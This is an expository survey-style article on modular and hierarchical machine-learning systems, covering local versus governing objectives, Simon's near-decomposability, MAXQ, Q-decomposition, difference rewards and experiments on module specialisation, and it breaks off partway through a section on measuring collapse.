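# Modular and hierarchical organisation of learned systems under a governing objective

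## Modules, objectives and the design question

Engineers build many machine-learning systems out of smaller learned parts. A voice assistant has one model that transcribes speech and another that works out what the speaker wants. A self-driving car has models that find objects, predict where they will move and plan a path. Some large language models contain many small subnetworks, only a few of which process any given word. The designers of all these systems must decide whether to give each part its own job, which it can learn and do alone, or to train every part only to improve one overall measure of success.

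Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, studied a small system that illustrates this decision. Two cameras sit side by side on a car. A learned model compares their images and estimates the disparity, $d$, which is how far each pixel shifts between the two views. The distance to that point is $C/d$, where $C$ is a constant of the cameras, so the shift is large for near objects and very small for distant ones. A fixed program turns the distances into a 3D point cloud, and a second learned model searches the images and the cloud for pedestrians.

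The detector's job seems obvious, but the depth estimator's is harder to specify, because "estimate depth accurately" leaves open which errors matter. With $C = 400$, an object with a disparity of 40 pixels is 10 metres away, and a one-pixel mistake moves the estimate to about 10.3 metres. At 8 pixels the object is 50 metres away, and the same mistake moves the estimate to about 57 metres. An engineer who scores the estimator in pixels counts the two mistakes equally, while one who scores it in metres counts the distant mistake about 28 times as heavily. The right choice depends on what the detector needs. Wu and colleagues found that a depth model can improve on its own score while the detectors that use it get worse.

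The alternative is to drop the separate score and train the depth estimator on whether the system finds pedestrians. The estimator's output can then drift towards whatever helps the detector. Another team that wants to use the same model for parking may find that the "depth map" no longer measures depth very well.

### The terms

A *module* is a component of a learned system with its own parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and identifiable inputs and outputs. The *governing objective* is the single measure of success designers use to train or judge the whole system. In the example, it is finding pedestrians. A *local objective* is a measure of success for one module's output, such as the error in the depth map. *End-to-end training* means training all the modules together on the governing objective, passing the error signal back through each one.

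Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, a survey that argues for modular design, gives the idea a general form. A model is modular if its output can be written as

$$f(x) = \phi(m_1(x), m_2(x), \dots, m_M(x)),$$

where each $m_i$ is a module with its own parameters and $\phi$ combines their outputs. Often a routing function $r(x)$ selects which modules run, and the combination is a weighted sum of the selected outputs, $\sum_{j \in r(x)} \alpha_j m_j(x)$. The formula puts no condition on how the modules got their parameters. It fits models that different companies trained years apart, and it fits modules that learned together from the first step.

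In a *flat* arrangement, no module sets goals for another. In a *hierarchical* arrangement, some modules set goals or choose tasks for others. IEEE's *Hierarchical Systems* defines hierarchy similarly, as ranked levels in which the higher ones set goals or constraints for the lower. The depth estimator and the detector are flat because one passes its output to the other, but neither gives the other a task.

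"Hierarchy" also has a wider meaning. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon (1962) used it for any system whose parts have parts of their own, and kept "formal hierarchy" for systems with a boss. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence* likewise calls a system hierarchical when it is modular and its modules divide into simpler modules. Its example is a trip abroad, which divides into tasks such as booking tickets and reaching the airport, and these divide further until each task is as simple as taking one step. A hierarchy can therefore consist entirely of modules, so "modular or hierarchical?" is a poor way to put the choice.

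Two further terms distinguish a network's structure from what its parts do. *Structural modularity* means that connections between groups of units are sparse. Researchers can measure it by treating the network as a graph and comparing the connections within groups to those between them. *Functional specialisation* means that a module does one identifiable job, and that this job depends on the module more than other jobs do. Researchers usually test for it by ablation, which means switching the module off and seeing what fails. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, point out that functional specialisation is much harder to measure, and that even fairly strong structural modularity may have no bearing on function.

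*Hidden coupling* is a dependence between modules that their stated interface does not show. Suppose two models make opposite mistakes, and a third has learned to rely on those mistakes cancelling out. If an engineer then corrects one of the first two, the third performs worse, even after it is retrained. Wu and colleagues construct this case and trace the general problem to learned models having no explicit specification of what they do, unlike well-designed software.

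### Connection, training and standalone use

Arguments about modularity often treat three separate questions as one: how the modules connect, whose objective trains them, and whether anyone can use one without the rest. General Motors' *Compound AI* (2026), for instance, presents self-driving as a choice between modular pipelines, pure end-to-end learning and a structured middle path. But a system can have both a pipeline and end-to-end learning, because the first is a way of connecting modules and the second is a way of training them.

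Dragomir Anguelov of the robotaxi company Waymo says in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that "you can still have modules and train things end-to-end." Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) reach the same view in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey of the research. Many systems keep maps, object lists and other intermediate structure, but researchers still call them end-to-end because training couples this structure to the final driving behaviour.

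Whether a module works on its own is a separate question from whether its objective is local. A pedestrian detector can have a purely local objective and still be useless without the depth model whose output it was trained to use. Conversely, a component trained as part of a whole system can be at least partly usable on its own. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving model with distinct components, through all of which the error signal passes during training. The components exchange learned embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning is set during training, and readable items such as objects and road elements. Understanding AI reports that engineers who know what was in a scene can therefore check whether the sensor component listed all of it. The check does not cover the embeddings, which may carry information that no engineer has named,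 and the component that plans the route may depend on them.

There are four basic designs, one for each combination of module arrangement and training objective. Whether a module can run alone is a separate question for each design.

| | Trained on the governing objective | Trained on local objectives |
|---|---|---|
| **Flat** | A standard mixture-of-experts layer: a router sends each word to a few small subnetworks ("experts"), and all of them learn from the same prediction error | Separately trained perception models, such as a depth estimator and a pedestrian detector |
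| **Hierarchical** | A two-level network trained end to end: the upper level passes instructions to the lower, and the final error adjusts both | A manager that sets subgoals for a worker, where the worker's reward is for reaching the subgoal |

The mixture-of-experts layer is a borderline case. Its router selects which experts run, which looks a bit like handing out work, but it doesn't give any expert a goal. No expert has a separate score on which it could succeed while the model as a whole fails. The manager and worker are also a mixed case, since the manager typically learns from the governing objective and only the worker has a local one.

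### Near-decomposability

Simon's parable of two watchmakers is the classic argument for building things from parts. Hora and Tempus both make watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers keep phoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. When the phone rings, he loses only the unit he is assembling.

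Suppose the chance of an interruption is 1 in 100 for each part added. Tempus finishes a watch only if 1,000 additions in a row go undisturbed, which happens about 44 times in a million attempts. Hora has to complete 111 units of ten parts for each watch (100 small, 10 larger and the watch itself), and each attempt at a unit succeeds about nine times in ten. Simon estimated that Tempus would need about 4,000 times as long, but his figures give about 2,000. He counted five additions for each of Hora's attempts, though most run to the full ten. The expected number of additions before $n$ in a row succeed is $((1-p)^{-n} - 1)/p$, which comes to about 2.3 million for Tempus's watch and 1,170 for all 111 of Hora's units. Simon used the example to show that complex things arise much faster when there are stable intermediate forms, and he did not want the number itself taken seriously.

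The parable assumes that a finished subassembly stays finished. Learned modules often break that assumption. For example, retraining the depth estimator changes the inputs to the detector built on top of it, which may then need retraining too.

Simon's more exact idea is *near-decomposability*. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good but imperfect insulation between rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. For a given temperature difference, heat flows quickly between cubicles in the same room and very slowly or not at all between cubicles in different rooms. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, each room evens out within hours, almost independently of the others, and the building as a whole evens out over days. During the slow phase, one thermometer per room is enough to predict what happens. Simon generalises that each subsystem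 behaves approximately independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run.

If a learned system had these properties, an engineer could study one module closely and represent all the others by a short summary, which is roughly what people hope for from modular AI. Simon cautions that nearly decomposable systems are common in nature but make up very few of all conceivable systems. We therefore cannot assume that training will produce one. He also cautions that weak links matter in the long run, since every room in the building ends up at the same temperature. The formal hierarchy of a human organisation, he remarks, "exists only on paper", because its members deal with each other in many ways that the chart leaves out. A learned system has the same problem when its modules are coupled in hidden ways.

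### The case for independent modules

Salatiello draws much of the case for modularity from engineering. With independent modules, designers can split a hard problem into easier ones, replace one module with a better version, add or remove modules, and reuse a module in a new system. When modules rarely depend on each other, a failure in one can also be kept from spreading to the rest. If each task has its own parameters, trained only on that task, learning a new task cannot damage an old one.

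The other main attraction of modular design is that it makes a system easier to inspect, which even people who have given up on the approach acknowledge. According to Understanding AI, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, says the company used to build explicit modules because they were much easier to debug. Wu and colleagues list more mundane reasons for modularity, which make joint training impractical in large systems: an outside supplier may own one of the models, some models need retraining every few hours and others hardly ever, and some use methods that an error signal cannot pass through.

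A different argument comes from builders of language-model agents, which plan a task and then carry it out with software tools. According to the survey *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), some researchers train only the planner, because noise from execution makes it harder to tell which plans were good. They object that end-to-end training teaches the planner badly, regardless of how it affects inspection.

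Salatiello concedes, though, that modular networks often fail to specialise and show no consistent gain when nobody knows how the task divides. When designers know the division and assign the modules accordingly, the networks generalise well to new combinations of familiar subtasks. The crux seems to be whether people can divide the problem into nearly independent parts. If they can, local objectives do little harm. Otherwise, the designers' module boundaries separate parts that depend on each other.

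### The case for governed modules

Supporters of a single objective start from the boundaries between modules. In *Planning-Oriented Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023) argued that standalone driving models let errors accumulate from stage to stage and coordinate poorly. They proposed choosing and training every earlier stage for its contribution to planning the car's path. This is meant to remove a mismatch described by Guan and colleagues, in which a perception module may improve on detection scores that are only weakly related to planning, then pass on a summary that omits information the planner needs.

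It is also unclear whether people can specify the right interface at all. Early self-driving programmers decided by hand what to record about a vehicle, such as its type, speed and turn signal. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI that no list of variables is sufficient for good driving. Elluswamy gives a similar reason for Tesla's change of course, saying that human values proved very difficult to write into code. Both remarks reflect the "Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's thesis that large general methods eventually outperform hand-built structure. Salatiello treats this thesis as the main rival view, and answers that scaling requires a great deal of money and energy and is running short of data.

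Even with a governing objective, someone has to decide how much each downstream task counts. In the camera system, one depth model serves both a pedestrian detector and a car detector, and Wu and colleagues warn that downstream tasks can have conflicting aims.

Companies that build driving systems disagree about whether to use a single network. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing single networks that run from sensor data to steering, while Waymo says pure end-to-end systems do not meet its safety bar. Yet Waymo has moved a long way in the same direction. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the industry's early collections of small specialised models "modular spaghetti" and prefers a few large models, plus a separate safety layer that checks every proposed path against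 physical limits and traffic law.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theory can prove that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, as in Simon's argument about building systems from stable parts, but researchers must still check whether trained networks meet those assumptions. Experiments on small networks can establish causes, because the researcher sets the structure and changes one thing at a time. Béna and Goodman varied the connections between modules and found that only extreme structural modularity led to functional specialisation. This result may not hold for networks millions of times larger.

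Studies of finished mixture-of-experts models have the right scale, but the researchers did not choose how the models were trained. Switching experts off shows which ones a model depends on, whereas observing which experts become active shows only a correlation. Large training runs that build in separable modules from the start can measure how much performance is lost to separability, provided there is a conventional model trained with similar compute for comparison. Experiments on language-model agents can compare a team under a coordinator with a team of equals, but any difference may come from the prompts or the amount of computation rather than the arrangement.

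Commercial systems face real conditions, and their makers know things about them that outsiders don't. But Waymo and Tesla differ in sensors, maps, data and architecture, so comparing their records cannot isolate the effect of modules. Both companies also have a stake in the question. Axios notes that the safety standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt favour Waymo's head start.

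## What theory says about giving modules their own goals

A depth estimator can improve on its own score while the detector that uses it gets worse. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, has mathematical results on when this kind of conflict happens and what it takes to prevent it.

At each step the system is in some *state*, takes an action and receives a numerical *reward*. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. The *value* of a state under a policy is the total reward the system can expect from then on if it follows the policy. Designers often discount later rewards by multiplying them by a factor $\gamma$ for each step of delay, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it arrives one step later. A *Q-value*, $Q(s,a)$, is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy after that.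 The governing objective is the expected total reward, and a local objective is a reward that applies to only one module.

### Subtasks with their own rewards

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) gives the full account of MAXQ, a method from the late 1990s for learning a task as a hierarchy of subtasks. The programmer writes the hierarchy, and the system learns a policy for each subtask. Each subtask has a rule for when it ends, a list of the actions and smaller subtasks it may use, and a *pseudo-reward* that scores the states in which it can end. Its policy maximises the ordinary reward collected along the way plus the pseudo-reward at the end.

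Dietterich's running example is a taxi on a five-by-five grid, which must fetch a passenger from one of four landmarks and deliver them to another. Every action costs 1 and a delivery earns 20. The whole task has two subtasks, "get" and "put", and both of them use a third, "navigate", which drives to a given landmark. MAXQ splits the value of each choice into two parts:

$$Q(i,s,a) = V(a,s) + C(i,s,a)$$

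Here $i$ is the parent task and $a$ is the subtask it chooses in state $s$. $V(a,s)$ is the reward collected during the subtask, and $C(i,s,a)$ is the reward the parent collects afterwards. Suppose the taxi is one move from the passenger, and the destination is seven moves from the passenger. The reward for "Get" is $-2$. The rest of the job brings a penalty of 8 and a reward of 20, for a net reward of 12, so the total is $-2 + 12 = 10$. "Get" splits in the same way into $-1$ for the drive and $-1$ for the pickup. Anyone inspecting the system can therefore see how much of the expected total comes from each level.

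This split is exact for every policy that fits the hierarchy, including the best one, but that does not mean training will find the best one. Dietterich distinguishes two standards. A policy is *hierarchically optimal* if it earns the most reward of all the policies that the hierarchy allows. It is *recursively optimal* if each subtask's policy is the best one given the policies of the subtasks below it, whatever is going on above. (Even a hierarchically optimal policy can fall short of the true optimum, because the programmer's hierarchy may exclude it.)

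The two standards can give different results even in a simple case. Suppose a robot has to leave a room and reach a goal outside, and each step gives a reward of -1. Door A is 3 steps away, and the goal is another 7 steps from there. Door B is 5 steps away, and the goal is another 2 steps from there. The first subtask is to leave the room, and the second is to reach the goal. If the pseudo-reward is the same at both doors, the first subtask learns to use door A because it is closer. The second then takes the shortest path from door A. The overall policy is recursively optimal because each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask, but it is not hierarchically optimal because the robot takes 10 steps when it could have taken 7 through door B.

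The programmer can fix this by giving each door a pseudo-reward equal to the total reward still to come after leaving through it. With pseudo-rewards of $-7$ at door A and $-2$ at door B, leaving by A scores $-10$ and leaving by B scores $-7$, so the subtask learns to use B. Dietterich shows that the right pseudo-rewards make the two standards coincide, as long as the subtask can use all the basic actions. But these pseudo-rewards are the values of the exits under the best overall policy, which are much of what the system was supposed to learn.

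In 1995, Dean and Lin described an iterative algorithm that doesn't require guessing the exit values correctly. It starts with arbitrary values, solves all the subtasks, uses the solutions to calculate what each exit is worth, and solves the subtasks again with the new values. For the two doors, one repetition is enough. Dietterich reports that the method provably reaches a hierarchically optimal policy, but that solving the hierarchy repeatedly is not always faster than solving the original problem without a hierarchy.

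Local goals can also cause much worse failures than three wasted steps. Suppose the robot can walk back through the doors, and the programmer counts the second subtask as successful when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the second room. Dietterich calls this a very natural definition, since it matches the one for the first room. But from most positions a door is closer than the goal, so the second subtask sends the robot back into the first room, the first subtask sends it out again, and the robot loops forever. A similar problem arose in a maze of corridors, where one subtask was meant to take the robot along a corridor to the next intersection. Unless the subtask's goal specified a *different* intersection, the robot learned to step back into the one it had just left. Both errors are easy to fix once noticed, but Dietterich warns that they can be hard to avoid in more complex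 problems.

Ties cause a less obvious problem. Suppose both doors are 4 steps away. Two policies for leaving the room now have the same local score, but one leaves the robot 7 steps from the goal and the other leaves it 2. The choice between them affects the parent's problem but not the subtask's score, so no test of the subtask against its stated goal would reveal this hidden coupling. Dietterich needs a fixed rule for breaking ties to prove that MAXQ settles on a single answer, but the rule only makes the outcome predictable and doesn't guarantee a good one.

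### Reuse against overall performance

The repaired subtask depends on its parent's goal. If the goal moves to a spot 2 steps from door A and 7 from door B, the subtask with the old penalties still sends the robot through door B. That route takes 12 steps, while the route through door A would take 5. The original subtask, which had no preference between doors, now happens to choose the better one.

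| What the exit subtask learns from | Steps, goal near B | Steps, goal near A | What the subtask must observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cost of leaving only | 10 | 5 | The robot's position |
| Fixed charges, set for the goal near B | 7 | 12 | The robot's position |
| Charges that follow the goal | 7 | 5 | The robot's position and the goal's |

The last row has the best totals, but its subtask is no longer a general skill of leaving rooms. It depends on what happens next, so it needs new charges for every new parent. The first row's totals are never better than the last row's, but a programmer can use its subtask anywhere without retraining it. Both the reuse and the loss in totals result from the termination rule and the pseudo-reward, which Dietterich describes as a barrier that stops information about value from passing between a subtask and its context.

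The barrier also lets a subtask ignore most of the state. For example, navigating a taxi to a landmark does not depend on whether there is a passenger in the back. Dietterich's *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* reports that, with such irrelevant details removed, the taxi's values fit in 632 numbers, against 3,000 for an ordinary learner with no hierarchy. MAXQ then learns much faster than the ordinary learner. If every subtask keeps track of everything, MAXQ needs 14,000 numbers and learns more slowly than the ordinary learner. So in this task the advantage came from what the subtasks could ignore, and dividing up the work did not help by itself.

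The corridor maze is a partial exception. It has no irrelevant details, and MAXQ stored 52,043 values while the ordinary learner needed fewer than 16,704. Dietterich still found that MAXQ learned about ten times faster, probably because the programmer had built a lot of knowledge about getting around obstacles into the subtasks. Even so, a policy that Dietterich wrote by hand using information about context was surely better than the best recursively optimal one.

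Dietterich says that recursively optimal policies "may be much worse", but prefers them because of the speed, and suggests relaxing the barrier where it does harm. Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2003), in *Policy-contingent abstraction for robust robot control*, made the same choice for Pearl, a robot that reminded nursing home residents about appointments and guided them around the building. Their planner solved the lowest subtasks first and then held them fixed. Once the robot had a policy for answering requests for information, the level above could treat all such requests as one thing. Pineau and colleagues judged the loss of hierarchical optimality minor compared with the benefit of a controller that could handle a problem of this size. Their judgment was plausible in this case, because exact methods could not solve the full problem at all.

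The trade-off is also less rigid than it appears in the table. *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition* (Marthi, Russell and Andre, 2006) breaks down the value of an exit from a subtask, level by level, into Q-values that belong to the tasks above. In many cases this representation is small, so the system can keep hierarchical optimality without every subtask storing facts about the whole world. The subtask still depends on its parents, but the dependence is explicit and compact, which is much better than ignoring it or letting it spread through everything the subtask learns.

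### Flat modules whose rewards add up

In the arrangements described so far, one module runs at a time, on instructions from the level above. In a flat arrangement, one action can affect the rewards of several modules. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied the case in which the overall reward is a sum, $r = r_1 + \dots + r_n$, with one module for each term. Each module learns Q-values for its own reward and sends them to an arbitrator for every available action. The arbitrator, which sets no goals for the modules, adds up the values for each action and takes the action with the highest total.

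Having each module report a value for every action is better than having it vote for one, because votes can miss a good compromise. Suppose "left" is worth 1 to module A and 0 to module B, "right" is the reverse, and "straight on" is worth 0.8 to each. Neither module would vote for "straight on", but it has the highest total value, 1.6, compared with 1 for each of the other actions.

The problem arises when each module computes its values as though it will make the next choice. Suppose going left gives module A a reward of 1, going right gives module B a reward of 1, and either choice ends the task. The system can also wait, which gives no reward and leaves everything unchanged. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting has a value of 0.9 for module A, because it could go left one step later, and 0.9 for module B, because it could go right. The arbitrator adds these values and gets 1.8 for waiting,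 against 1 for left and 1 for right, so the system waits. Because nothing has changed at the next step, it keeps waiting forever.

Each module's estimate is correct for a world in which that module is in charge, but the two estimates cannot both come true. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces the name "illusion of control" for this error to Russell and Zimdars. The general reason is an inequality:

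$$\sum_j \max_{a} Q_j(s,a) \;\geq\; \max_{a} \sum_j Q_j(s,a)$$

The left side uses each module's own best action, while the right side uses a single action for all of them. The gap is largest when the modules' best actions differ, so the system overrates the states where it has put off choosing between them.

Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, call such states attractors and work out when they occur. If going left gives a reward of $r_1$ and going right gives $r_2$, the system waits forever whenever $\gamma$ exceeds both $r_1/(r_1+r_2)$ and $r_2/(r_1+r_2)$. This can happen even when the rewards are unequal. If left gives 2 and right gives 1, waiting has a value of $0.9 \times 3 = 2.7$, which is more than the 2 for going left. Laroche and colleagues compare this to Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves because it cannot choose between food and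 water, but point out that the cause is different. The donkey is stuck because its options are tied, which a coin flip would fix, but adding randomness does not help here because the system assigns waiting a higher value than either move.

They also prove that attractors cannot occur if no module ever rates an action as worse than losing a turn. Some scheduling problems meet this condition, since working on one job only delays the others, but navigation doesn't, because a step towards one target is often a step away from another.

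The remedy is for each module to learn from the choices the arbitrator actually makes. Suppose the system would go left at the next step. Waiting is then worth 0.9 to module A and nothing to module B, for a total of 0.9, while going left now scores 1, so the system goes left. A system that starts out stuck waiting also recovers. If each update fully replaces the old estimate, it multiplies the value of waiting by 0.9, and the total falls from 1.8 to below 1 after six updates.

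The standard algorithm that learns from actual choices is Sarsa. Q-learning, the other standard algorithm, assumes that the learner will take its own best action next. Russell and Zimdars showed that the whole system reaches a globally optimal policy if every module uses Sarsa, and that it can fail to do so if every module uses Q-learning. Laroche and colleagues give a short proof of a closely related result. Let $a^*$ be the action with the highest total in the next state $s'$, and let $\alpha$ be the learning rate. Module $j$ updates its estimate by

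$$Q_j(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_j(s,a) + \alpha\left[r_j + \gamma\, Q_j(s',a^*)\right].$$

Adding this up over all the modules gives

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right],$$

which is ordinary Q-learning for the system as a whole. The modules learn separately, from separate rewards, and the total behaves as though there were only one learner. It therefore reaches the optimum whenever ordinary Q-learning would, which requires a table with an entry for every state and action, endless trials of every action in every state, and a learning rate that shrinks at a suitable pace.

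The proof also requires every module to observe the full state. This is a serious restriction, since modules are appealing partly because each can use a small piece of the problem. The arbitrator's choice depends on what all the modules report, so to a module that observes only its own piece, the choice will seem to vary for no reason in the same situation. Laroche and colleagues could not guarantee convergence in that case, but they could for a version in which every module plans as if future actions will be random. That version has no attractors, but assuming random actions makes it poor at long-term planning.

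This flaw can stay hidden in familiar conditions, where modules may score well even though their values don't fit together. Laroche and colleagues describe earlier work on a simplified Pac-Man game in which modules with the illusion of control learned faster and ended up playing better than several conventional deep-learning systems. When they added noise, these modules became very unstable. Modules that learned from the arbitrator's choices scored about as well without the noise and held up when it was added.

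Learning from the arbitrator's choices has much the same drawback as in the two-doors example. Module A's Q-values now measure how well A will do under this arbitrator and alongside these other modules, rather than how well it could do alone. If an engineer removes module B or changes its reward, A's values become out of date even if A itself is unchanged. An engineer who wants interchangeable modules can still train each one in isolation and add up the results, which *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes as a low-fidelity approximation to the optimal values that takes little computation.

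Additive modules make decisions easier to explain. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues split rewards into types that mean something to people, so that an observer can see what the system gave up by choosing one action over another. They look for the smallest set of reasons sufficient to account for the choice. But the explanation is only as good as the Q-values behind it. Under the illusion of control, the explanation for waiting would be 0.9 for module A plus 0.9 for module B, a correct sum of two rewards that the system would never collect.

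### When a local gain is a gain for the whole

The exit charges and the Sarsa remedy each apply to one type of system. Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, looked for a general condition on local objectives. Let $z$ be the list of all the modules' choices, $G(z)$ the score of the whole system, and $g_i(z)$ the local score of module $i$. They call a system *factored* if, for any two lists $z$ and $z'$ that differ only in what module $i$ chose,

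$$g_i(z) > g_i(z') \iff G(z) > G(z').$$

In words, any change that improves or worsens either the module's score or the total must do the same to the other. The exit subtask fails this test when its score counts only the cost of leaving. Switching from door B to door A improves its score from $-5$ to $-3$ but worsens the total from $-7$ to $-10$. With the right charges, its score equals the total, so it passes.

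The easiest way to meet the condition is to give every module the overall score, $g_i = G$, but random variation from the other modules then makes it hard for each module to detect its own effect. For example, in a system of 100 modules whose contributions sum to the overall score, one module might be comparing two options, the better of which adds 1 to the total. If the other 99 are also experimenting, and each adds or subtracts 1 at random, their combined contribution has a standard deviation of about 10, ten times the effect the module needs to detect. It would have to try each option nearly 800 times to reduce the standard error of the comparison to half the size of the effect. Wolpert and Tumer describe this as a poor signal-to-noise ratio, and it gets worse as the system grows. They illustrate it with stock options, which give everyone in a company a stake in the overall result but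 work better in small companies, where employees can see what difference they make.

Their solution is to subtract something that the module cannot influence. The simplest version is

$$D_i(z) = G(z) - G(z_{-i}, c_i),$$

where $z_{-i}$ stands for the choices of all the other modules and $c_i$ is a fixed default choice for module $i$. The second term does not depend on what module $i$ does. Any change in its choice therefore moves $D_i$ and $G$ by exactly the same amount, so the condition holds whatever default the designer picks. If the default amounts to switching the module off, $D_i$ is the difference between the system's score with the module and its score without it, or in other words the result of an ablation. In the example of the 100 modules, the other 99 contributions cancel and the module sees its own effect with no noise at all. When contributions interact, some noise usually remains.

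Wolpert and Tumer called this version the Wonderful Life Utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what the world would have been like without him. It is now more commonly called *difference rewards*, the name Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues use.

A variant replaces the fixed default with the module's average behaviour, so the module's score depends on whether its choice beat its own average. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, by Tumer and Wolpert, compared both versions with the overall score on a problem with 100 learners. Each learner decided whether to include one faulty measuring device in a group whose errors were meant to cancel out. Learners that received the overall score did worse than a simple search that generated new combinations and kept the improvements. Learners scored against their own average did best, and their advantage over the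 search grew to a factor of 20 with 1,000 devices. Only the average-based version made effective use of the extra devices.

Computing a difference reward requires working out how the whole system would have scored if the module had done something else, which may mean running the system again for every module. The average-based version is also circular, as Wolpert and Tumer acknowledge, because changing a module's reward changes its behaviour, which changes the average that the reward depends on. And although each module receives its own difference reward, it cannot learn in isolation, because $G$ cannot be computed without the rest of the system.

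A factored system also may not find the best overall result. Suppose two modules exchange data, and each can use an old or a new format. The system scores 1 if both use the old format, 2 if both use the new one, and 0 if they differ. If both start with the old format, whichever module switched first would lower the overall score, and therefore its own reward under any reward that meets the condition. Each module is doing the best it can given the other's choice, so both stay with the worse format. Wolpert and Tumer's guarantee covers changes by one module at a time, not improvements that need several modules to change together.

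Some designs for teams of learning agents use a related condition. *ICMAPE* (2026), a method for agents that explore together, assumes that the team's Q-value never falls when one agent's Q-value rises. If each agent then takes the action that is best by its own Q-values, the team gets the best joint action. The assumption fails in the example of the two formats, because the first module's best choice is whichever format the second module uses, and no fixed ranking of the first module's options can capture that. The assumption therefore holds only where one agent's best choice doesn't depend on another's choice.

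### From tables to trained networks

A large neural network does not satisfy the conditions of these proofs. The proofs assume that the learner visits each state many times, which is feasible for the taxi's 500 states, but a language model rarely sees the same long text twice. They also assume that the learner can correct one entry in its table without changing the others. A network stores all its estimates in shared parameters, so correcting one changes many others. Summing the updates of separate networks is therefore not the same as updating one network, and the argument about Sarsa no longer holds exactly. *ICMAPE* acknowledges this and uses learned approximations of the agents' Q-values where its theory uses the true ones.

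The theory also takes the modules as given. In MAXQ, a programmer writes the hierarchy, and Russell and Zimdars start from a reward that is already split into separate terms. A standard mixture-of-experts model has neither a hand-written hierarchy nor a split reward, so these theorems do not predict whether its experts will learn identifiable jobs.

The counterexamples still hold. A proof that a method works needs all its assumptions, whereas the robot at the two doors and the system that waits forever need only show that a failure is possible. Networks can represent both situations, so using networks does not by itself remove the problem. But a counterexample doesn't establish how often the failure happens in practice or how much it hurts performance. The robot lost three steps because of where the doors were, and with other distances it could have lost none or a hundred. Likewise, only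 experiments can measure how much performance is lost by committing to a subtask.

Theory gives even less support for adjusting local rewards while a system is running. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* acknowledges that this strategy almost always rests on an assumption rather than a proof, because the mathematics describes a system whose rules stay fixed. Optimas, which learns a local reward for each component of a language-model system, also has weaker theoretical support because it must estimate from data the agreement between local and global rewards that Wolpert and Tumer could derive.

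Engineers can at least test that agreement by changing one module, holding the rest fixed, and comparing the change in its own score with the change in the whole system's score. A single case where the two scores move in opposite directions shows that the local objective is misaligned, as it was for the depth estimator. Passing the test is much weaker evidence of alignment, because the test covers only the changes someone tried, with the other modules as they were at the time.

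## Small-network experiments on whether modules specialise by themselves

The theory of local rewards assumes that someone has already divided the work among the modules. Most builders of modular networks instead supply some modules and a router, train everything end to end on the governing objective, and hope that each module specialises. Several groups have tested whether this happens, using networks and tasks simple enough that they knew what a sensible division would look like. Training usually produced such a division only in part.

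### Data with a known division of labour

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, ran a very large test of this kind. In their simplest task, each example contains two random numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a label $c$ that says which of $R$ rules applies. The correct answer is

$$y = \alpha_c x_1 + \beta_c x_2,$$

so each rule is just a different pair of multipliers. If rule 1 has multipliers 2 and $-1$, the inputs 3 and 4 give 2. If rule 2 has multipliers 0.5 and 1, the same inputs give 5.5. A network with $R$ modules could devote one module to each rule, and the label tells it which rule to apply. It is hard to think of an easier case for specialisation.

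They compared four models with roughly equal numbers of parameters. The monolithic model is a single network. The modular model has one module per rule and adds up the modules' weighted outputs. Each module computes its own weight from the numbers and the label. A variant computes the weights from the label alone, so the numbers cannot skew them. In the oracle model, the researchers assign each rule to its own module in advance. Given enough capacity, the other three models can compute anything the oracle can, so when they do worse, the cause is probably training.

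Mittal and colleagues varied the number of rules from 2 to 32 and repeated the comparison for five model sizes, three types of network, two types of output, and many random sets of rules and starting points. They trained about 20,000 models in total. The oracle performed best in most comparisons and learned faster. Its advantage was largest when there were many rules. The ordinary modular model generally outperformed the monolithic one, but often by a small margin, and with only a few rules the monolithic model sometimes did better.

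The label-only variant did better than the ordinary modular model but worse than the oracle. Its router only had to learn a one-to-one matching between labels and modules, but training often failed to find it.

### Measuring collapse and alignment

One way for a modular network to go wrong is *collapse*, in which some modules do little or nothing and others cover several rules. Let $p(m)$ be module $m$'s average share of the work when all $R$ rules are equally common. Mittal and colleagues define worst-case collapse as

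$$C_W = 1 - R \min_m p(m).$$

If four modules do 40, 30, 20 and 10% of the work, worst-case collapse is $1 - 4 \times 0.1 = 0.6$. It would be 0 if all four shared the work equally, and 1 if any of them did nothing.

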